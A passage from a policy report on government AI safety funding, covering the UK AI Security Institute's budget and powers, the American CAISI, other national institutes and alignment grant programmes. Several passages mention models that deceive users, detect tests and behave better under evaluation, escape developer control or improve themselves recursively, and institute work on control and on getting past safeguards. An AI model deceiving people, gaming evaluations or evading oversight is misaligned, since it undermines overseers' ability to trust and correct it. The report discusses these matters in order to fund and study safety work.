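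The funding discussed at Bridgetown was mostly for widening access to AI. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help developing countries acquire skills, data and computing power, and participants suggested regional pools of AI chips. This could help more countries test AI in their own languages, in which models are often less safe. This funding would not pay directly for the alignment research that Ord had recommended. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money and persuade governments to write the framework.

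## The British institute from 2024 to 2026: budget, powers and change of name

Most of what Britain has spent on AI safety since 2023 has gone to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Taskforce. By 2026 it had more than a hundred technical staff and had tested more than thirty of the most advanced models, but it still had no legal power over the companies that built them.

### The budget and the £700 million figure

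AISI started with the Taskforce's £100 million, which covered the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25. In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave the institute £240 million out of £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran AISI, published yearly figures that October (DSIT, 2025).

| Financial year | Budget | Basis |
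|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 and 2024/25 | £100m for the two years | The Taskforce's initial funding |
| 2025/26 | £66m | DSIT budget |
| 2026/27 | £60m | DSIT plan |
| 2027/28 | £60m | DSIT plan |
| 2028/29 | £60m | DSIT plan |
| 2029/30 | £60m | DSIT plan |
| **Seven years** | **£406m** | |

These are planned budgets, and DSIT described its figures as a guide that might not match the final accounts. The plan cut the institute's money by 9 per cent in 2026/27 and then held it flat, so inflation would reduce what it could buy. DSIT intended the money to "maintain current operations". Over the same four years, it planned to raise the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's budget from £220 million to £400 million a year. AISI's £240 million was about 0.4 per cent of the department's research budget.

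The official budgets for the institute add up to well under two thirds of the roughly £700 million that people often say Britain promised it over seven years. That figure probably comes from treating the first £100 million, which covered two years, as an annual sum and multiplying it by seven.

In 2023 ministers promised only to hold funding at its 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute still needed it. Whether £60 million a year meets that promise depends on how they divided the original £100 million between the first two years. If they split it evenly, the 2024/25 level was £50 million, and the later budgets exceed it. But the Taskforce was tiny for most of its first year, so the second year's share may well have been more than £60 million.

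The Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the package's aims as spreading the benefits of AI across the country, helping British AI firms to grow and protecting the public from threats. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, put AISI's share at £120 million, half of the £240 million the institute was already due to receive over the four years to March 2030.

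If the institute received this money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million. The £700 million figure is based on that amount in all seven years. Spreading the money over a longer period would add less each year. Even if the institute receives all of it by March 2030, the seven-year total will be £526 million.

A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) described a different £700 million, made up of £500 million from the Budget and £200 million from the previous Spending Review. This money is for testing frontier AI, but also for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not the institute's budget either.

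### The biosecurity laboratory

Healey's package also included £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The largest biosecurity project is a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The lab is backed by up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments", according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

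Only a third of that sum is public money. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026) breaks it into £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in technology credits, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters. A credit lets the laboratory use a company's technology without paying for it. Adding credits to cash overstates the budget, because a credit costs the company less than its face value and the laboratory can't use it to pay a biologist, though it does help researchers who would otherwise have had to buy the service.

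The laboratory is closer to pandemic defence than to the technical AI research that Ord recommended. It could reduce the harm from someone using AI to design a pathogen, whichever company's model they used, but it would not make any model better aligned. The credits are also awkward because another part of the British government tests the same companies' models for biological risks.

### Staff and computing

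The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and, according to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, more than a hundred technical staff about two years later. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete, who had earlier worked in Downing Street, was a director by September.

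A hundred specialists at £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, less than a third of the 2025/26 budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, outside contractors, computing and a grant programme of more than £15 million. The institute also has resources beyond its budget, because it has priority access to public supercomputers that it shares with other researchers. The supercomputer programme is now worth more than £1.5 billion.

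### What the institute does with the money

The institute tests models before and after their release, does its own research and advises ministers. Before a release, its staff try to get the new model to do dangerous things and look for ways around the safeguards meant to make it refuse. They then tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to change.

According to a ministerial answer of March 2026, the institute's testing had found "a large number" of weaknesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers dealt with before release. This is the best evidence that the testing makes models safer, but it comes from the government that funds the work, and the answer does not specify how many weaknesses there were or how serious they were.

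Besides misuse, the institute studies alignment and control, which means finding ways to supervise an AI system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. It examines whether models could copy themselves, carry out AI research or manipulate people. It also gives away Inspect, the evaluation software it built, so other governments and researchers can run similar tests without writing their own tools. Inspect is the kind of public good that Ord thought single countries would be reluctant to fund.

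The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests. According to the technology news site DIGIT, models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that would require an expert with up to ten years' experience. Models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, against less than 5 per cent two years earlier. The length of the cyber tasks that models could do without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would rise from one hour to eight hours in two years.

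### The change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

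The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, the main subjects removed from its priorities. The institute gained closer ties with the national security agencies and a team working on criminal misuse. Ministers connected these changes to the economy. The written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) described the prosperity they expected from AI and said that "none of that is possible" unless Britain could mitigate the risks.

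Researchers who study discrimination had the most to lose, because work like the Taskforce's Bletchley demonstration on social class no longer fitted the institute's stated priorities. Some research on society continued under headings such as human influence and societal resilience.

The change of name made little practical difference to work on unaligned AI, the subject of Ord's recommendations. Although every example in Kyle's letter involved a person using AI to do harm, the institute continued to study loss of control. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that it studied "risks from autonomous systems" as well as weapons and crime (see Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), and alignment and control were both still on its list of research areas in mid-2026. The new name may even have protected this work politically, since a government that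 wants growth can more easily defend spending on security.

### Voluntary access

AISI sees a new model only if the developer agrees. By 2026 it had access agreements with the major developers and, because of its reputation, some unusual privileges. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In a House of Lords debate that June, a minister said that the institute had used early access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, to identify risks in advance.

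In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about it in the Commons. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before, but did not directly deny the report. If the report was right, a company with one of the best records of cooperation could withhold its models from the institute whenever it chose, and the institute could do nothing about it.

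The institute also cannot stop a release after it has seen a model. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised this in the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. She said that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She noted that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release. The images are an imperfect example, because the institute concentrates on catastrophic and criminal uses, and a test for weapons knowledge would not have revealed the problem. But even if its staff had predicted the problem, they could only have asked xAI to fix it.

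The institute is also fairly hard for Parliament to question. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked in July 2026 for a meeting as part of an inquiry into AI and work. In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when MPs would be away. This matters more because the institute works by private agreement with companies, so the public can't see most of what it finds.

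### The law that has not arrived

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill. Kyle said in November 2024 that the law would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day.

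By early December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied by describing its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". In the May 2026 exchange with Dodds, the minister cited existing regulations for AI "at the point of use", a new power over chatbots that produce illegal content, and "some voluntary requirements on top of that". This was still largely the approach of the 2022 policy paper, which left general-purpose models without a regulator.

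The institute has not become an arm's-length body either. Computer Weekly reported that after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government moved it from the technology department into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. The institute's directors can now reach the prime minister more easily, but they are closer to the politicians their findings might embarrass.

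There is a reasonable case against legislating quickly. Britain hosts few of the companies that build frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Singer consider privileged access to those models valuable for national security and growth. A company facing new legal duties might share only what the law required, or release its models in Britain later than elsewhere. Ros Taylor described the institute as following "a delicate path" between staying close to the developers and responding to growing calls for regulation (Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*).

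The September report weakens that case, because a national safety system should not depend on goodwill that a company can withdraw at any time. A narrow law could require companies to let the institute test any frontier model before they sell it in Britain, without giving the institute the power to ban anything. That would address the access problem but not the one Dodds raised. A power to block releases would go further, but it would apply only within Britain and would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control in California.

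Some parliamentarians want much more. In July 2026, one wrote in PoliticsHome that they planned to table a bill that September to prohibit developing superintelligent AI in Britain and to seek an international ban. They argued that nobody would control such a system, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

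### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, the institute gave ministers its most dramatic advice so far in a four-page letter from its directors to Burnham, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and he published the whole letter that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript of the exchange.

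The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs a better one, without people taking part. Each round could be faster than the last. People would have fewer chances to notice if a system had acquired unintended goals, and it might pass those goals on to its successor.

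They concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, and gave no date or probability in the passages Burnham quoted. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

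Eight years after the House of Lords committee set superintelligence aside, the government's specialists told the prime minister that the current course of AI development could lead to loss of control. This is very close to the worry in Ord's book.

Burnham accepted the warning. He told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI and proposed four principles, which his office called guardrails:

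- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

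Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other governments, and to companies that wanted an independent evaluation of their models.

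The institute's advice gave official backing to a position he was already preparing to take, so the letter was probably not what changed his mind. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before making his statement. He said some people in the companies had told him that intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. He was also dealing with a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI had assisted. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

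Byrne asked whether the companies would follow these principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work on its safety measures. Burnham replied that he had drawn partly on his talks with the companies, and called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

They are not yet requirements. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and it announced no bill on frontier AI. It did promise the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Under that bill, a hospital or water company would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but AI developers would not have to show the institute their models.

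## Safety institutes in the United States and other countries

The United States announced its own AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak announced the British one. By early 2025, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India had followed, the European Union had opened an AI Office, and a group of Chinese institutions had formed a counterpart. Funding spread much more slowly. Most of the leading AI companies are American, but Congress gives the American body no more than $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

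### The American institute and its first budget

The Biden administration put the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. Congress initially set aside no money for it. Two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for funding, and in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Office of Senator Todd Young welcomed the $10 million in the March 2024 spending bill.

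The bill provided "up to" $10 million, so NIST could spend less. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the money a "down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The institute was to help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks. It worked with a consortium of 200 companies and organisations.

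In late 2024 it tested models with AISI before their release. Like AISI, it depended on companies' consent and could not block a product.

### The change of purpose in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

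Much of the testing work continued. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which had also been the Taskforce's first priorities. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name four months earlier.

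CAISI also had two duties quite different from AISI's. It would assess foreign AI systems, including whether an adversary had hidden a backdoor in one, and follow the international competition in AI. It would also represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Ord had wanted countries to accept shared burdens for the sake of safety, but the American government had now given its safety testers the job of resisting some of them.

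Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable" risks also left little room for work on loss of control, which nobody can fully demonstrate before it happens. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Alignment research could fit under "secure deployment", but none of the five areas requires it.

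Although the administration disliked the word "safety", CAISI's testing agreements came to cover more developers than they had under the previous administration. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after release. Officials had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions.

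### The same body under a third name

In the autumn of 2026, CAISI began to appear in official documents under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same six duties as the 2025 statement, in almost the same words, with "AI" changed to "SI". It also lists assessments that CAISI completed under its old name.

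The centre's new name follows Trump's preferred term for AI. At the end of September, he announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He met the companies on 29 September, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) was last modified the next day. The term now covers AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre has been told to prepare for systems more capable than people.

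In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

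### What Congress has paid and proposed

| Measure | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2024 | Up to $10m | Law |
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Law |
| House Appropriations Committee's recommendation for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15m | Not law |
| House Science Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m a year | Not law |
| Amendment to that bill | $100m a year | Withdrawn |

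Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). It gave NIST $1.85 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI's share was thus about half of one per cent of NIST's budget and less than a fifth of its AI money. The ceiling on CAISI's funding was the same as in 2024, so Schumer's down payment had not led to an increase.

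For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million, an increase of $5 million. NIST would have to use part of the $15 million for grants on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. That work could help the government enforce export controls, but it would leave less than the full increase for testing models.

The bill from the House Science Committee would give the centre a basis in law, which would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish. The committee approved it unanimously in June. It authorises $20 million a year, which sets a level for later budgets but provides no money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because he said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center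 measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

None of this was settled by early December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding for the government runs out on 11 December and that negotiations continue.

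OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests, but OpenAI might well prefer one voluntary federal tester to dozens of state regulators. Obernolte is also working on a draft law that would combine a permanent federal centre with limits on many state AI laws.

The United States probably spends more on testing than the $10 million, because the centre leads only unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which have their own budgets. Still, $10 million would pay for only 40 specialists at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

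### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems of coordination with the Commerce Department.

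By November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Some critics feared political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Burnham had moved the British institute, AISI, into his own office that summer. That raises the same worry about softened findings, but AISI had far more staff and money than the US centre, and a settled group of directors.

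According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems had ceased. Some of its public work has continued. NIST has since posted guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test their models, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

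Public information about American models has become scarce. The centre has announced work with leading American developers, but most of the models whose evaluations it has publicised since June 2025 are Chinese, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai. These results help American buyers decide whether to trust a foreign product, but they don't cover the systems most Americans use. Trump's government has also not explained how it will check whether companies keep to the September pact, which he described as "tremendous self-policing".

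### Institutes in other countries

The other bodies have quite different purposes. Several are small units within existing agencies, so part of their cost is hidden in those agencies' budgets.

| Country | Body | Started | Main task | Funding or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Test frontier models and research their risks | £66m in 2025/26 |
| United States | CAISSI, originally the U.S. AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Test models and develop voluntary standards | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 |
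| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Part of the European Commission |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Write guidance on testing | Hosted by the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Research testing and safer model design | Hosted by a university centre that received S$50m in 2022 |
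| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Fund and carry out safety research | C$50m over five years |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluate risks and develop tests | Hosted by a state electronics research institute |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Coordinate research at universities and other partners | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission |
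| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Represent Chinese institutions in international work on safety | A coalition of existing institutions |

Canada's C$50 million is about US$7 million a year, so the United States spends only slightly more on its centre than a country with an economy less than a tenth the size. This is roughly what we would expect from Ord's argument about public goods, since Americans also benefit from AISI's findings. But the United States has the least excuse for waiting, because its companies build most of the models and its government could most easily regulate them.

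Singapore's S$50 million is not directly comparable. The government gave it to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University two years before the centre became the country's safety institute, and the centre also worked on other technologies, such as ways to analyse private data without revealing it.

Unlike the other institutes, the European AI Office has legal powers over AI companies. Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. AISI has more experience of testing but cannot compel a company to cooperate. The Office also promotes AI in Europe and helps carry out the rest of the Act, so its total budget overstates its spending on safety.

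China's association differs most from the British approach, in which a single government team tests AI models before release. It brings together a government think tank, universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to. India's institute also relies on partners, who study problems in Indian conditions and languages.

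### The international network

In November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, the American commerce and state departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India were not among them.

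The members' most practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and learned that small differences in method could change the results. For example, if one team lets a model try a question several times and another allows a single attempt, their scores will differ, and a company could quote whichever looked better. In later exercises, testers examined models in ten languages and then agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or running code.

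This work is useful, and no country could do it alone. But it falls well short of the shared risk thresholds that governments discussed in Seoul, because those would require governments to agree on how much risk to allow as well as how to measure it.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network and its two best-known members had now all dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fairly describes the network's work and was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept. Since then, the members have published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation. The network has no power over companies or its own members.

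### Why the institutes spread

New models partly explain why governments created these bodies, since all of them appeared after ChatGPT. But they do not explain why so many governments chose a small institute without legal powers. Ministers in Tokyo and Ottawa could instead have set up a new regulator, started a research programme or done nothing.

Imitation of Britain better explains the form these institutes took. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India all called theirs an "AI Safety Institute". The American case is less clear, because the Biden administration announced its institute within days of Britain's and in the same week as a long executive order on AI, which officials must have been preparing for months. The European Union did not copy Britain. Its AI Office exists mainly to enforce the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021.

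The dates suggest that diplomacy also mattered a great deal. The United States announced its institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit, and Singapore's appeared in the same month as the Seoul summit. Canada opened its institute about a week before the San Francisco meeting, and South Korea opened its own about a week after. India announced its institute less than two weeks before the Paris summit, where the Chinese association debuted. Japan is the main exception, though it had led the G7's talks on advanced AI in 2023.

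Few longtermist organisations worked in Japan, South Korea or India, so local advocates are unlikely to be the reason those countries set up institutes. Longtermist organisations could still have had an indirect effect if they helped to persuade Britain, which started the summits and offered a model to copy. Diplomacy would also explain the small budgets, because a government that wants a place in international talks needs an institute, but one costing a few million dollars a year is enough.

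## Government grants and computing for alignment research

The safety institutes mostly test models that companies have already built, but *The Precipice* recommended technical research on aligning AI and on other ways to make it safe. Governments have funded some of this research through grants to universities, non-profits and companies, and have built supercomputers that safety researchers can use.

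### Testing a model and aligning one

An evaluation shows only how a model behaved on the tests it was given, but an aligned model also has to behave well in situations nobody thought to test.

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks in which it could gain by deceiving the user, and it never does. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model deceives people in fewer than about three tasks in 1,000. If users set it a million such tasks a day, it could still deceive them almost 3,000 times. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the tasks users set. A model that can detect tests may behave better in them, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

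RESI, a non-profit working on AI that is safe by design, argues that testing is crucial for finding failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made much the same point about ordinary software around 1970. Alignment researchers still need tests to tell whether a new training method has worked. But a government that funds only tests may learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to make a safer one.

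In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks grant applicants to work on either of two problems. One is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, which researchers call control. The other is how to design systems that don't try, which is alignment in the narrow sense. Ord's two examples of other safety research, containment and tripwires, are both forms of control.

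The main public programmes differ a lot in how closely they match his request.

| Programme | Public sponsor | Sum | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation | $10.9m, partly private | Call in 2023, awards in 2024 | Safety of machine-learning systems |
| Responsible AI UK | UK Research and Innovation | £31m | From 2023 | Responsible uses of AI |
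| Safeguarded AI | Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59m | From 2024 | Mathematical proofs of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI and UK Research and Innovation | Up to £8.5m | Announced in 2024 | Society's resilience to AI |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | Up to £200,000 a project | From March 2025 | Misuse, safeguards and other security problems |
| The Alignment Project | AISI and partners | £27m, partly private | Launched in 2025, awards in 2026 | Alignment and control |
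| AI Forge | US defence research agency and National Science Foundation | $750,000 to $3m a project | From 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness |

### American grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the scientific research at American universities, invited proposals in February 2023, two months before Britain announced its £100 million for the Taskforce. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had deadlines that May and the following January. NSF wanted researchers to make systems "robust to extreme events" and find ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. Robustness was one of the four areas in *Future Proof*, and such monitoring is similar to Ord's tripwires.

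In June 2024, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each (Cooper, 2024). Not all of this was public money, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If all of that grant went to these projects, taxpayers paid no more than $5.9 million, a little over half. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

The newer American programme began with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work with NSF and CAISI on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (resistance to deliberate attacks). This work was much closer to the technical research in Ord's book than any of the duties the administration had given CAISI a month earlier.

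According to DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026), the agency drew up its list of research problems partly at a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies. In June, DARPA (2026) asked American universities for ideas and expected to pay between $750,000 and $3 million for projects lasting up to a year. By August, 129 institutions had joined the forum through which universities would compete for the money. But more than a year after the Action Plan, the programme had yet to pay for any research, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects.

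NSF's *AI Forge* presents the work as a contribution to national security. The work could still be useful for alignment, since a method that shows a military officer why a model gave certain advice could also help a hospital. But the officials running it may prefer problems that matter to the armed forces now over ones that will matter only for more capable systems.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

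Britain's largest grant programme set up for AI safety is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Future Proof* had suggested ARIA as one of the channels for safety research.

David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do. In a power grid, for example, engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and write a precise specification of what must never happen, such as a voltage outside safe limits. An AI system would propose a way of running the grid and prove that the modelled grid would stay within those limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the plan. ARIA (2025) called the resulting system a "gatekeeper" because it would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

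This approach is attractive because people need to trust only the program that checks the proof, which is much simpler than the AI that proposes the plan. But the proof applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers left out something important, such as a way for the AI to mislead a human operator, a correct proof would not protect against it.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning needed for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the latest four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

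ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong. Officials published a revised plan in May 2026 and now concentrate on free software for checking proofs and on cybersecurity, under a new director, Nora Ammann. By December ARIA was inviting teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall mathematically proven to be secure, which could protect water systems or air traffic control.

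Cancelling the £18 million award was probably right if companies were about to do the same work. It also left Britain's biggest programme closer to cyber defence than to alignment. The new tools could still help people supervise AI systems that write code, because a system must prove that its code is correct in every case and cannot pass by exploiting gaps in a set of tests. However, proving that a firewall works correctly does not show what goals the AI that wrote it has.

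### From resilience to alignment in Britain

The other early British programmes were mostly about the effects of AI on society. Responsible AI UK, a £31 million programme led from the University of Southampton, funds research on subjects such as AI in policing and healthcare. This research may prevent harm, but little of it concerns AI that pursues the wrong goals.

AISI's first grants also had a different purpose, "systemic" safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI more than the models themselves. Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* gives deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples. Ministers announced up to £8.5 million for the grants at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Shahar Avin, on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to lead the programme.

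The first phase of the UK government's research programme was worth £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. UK AISI's *Grants* reports that 20 projects were under way. It also describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as attacks on AI systems and attempts to get past their safeguards.

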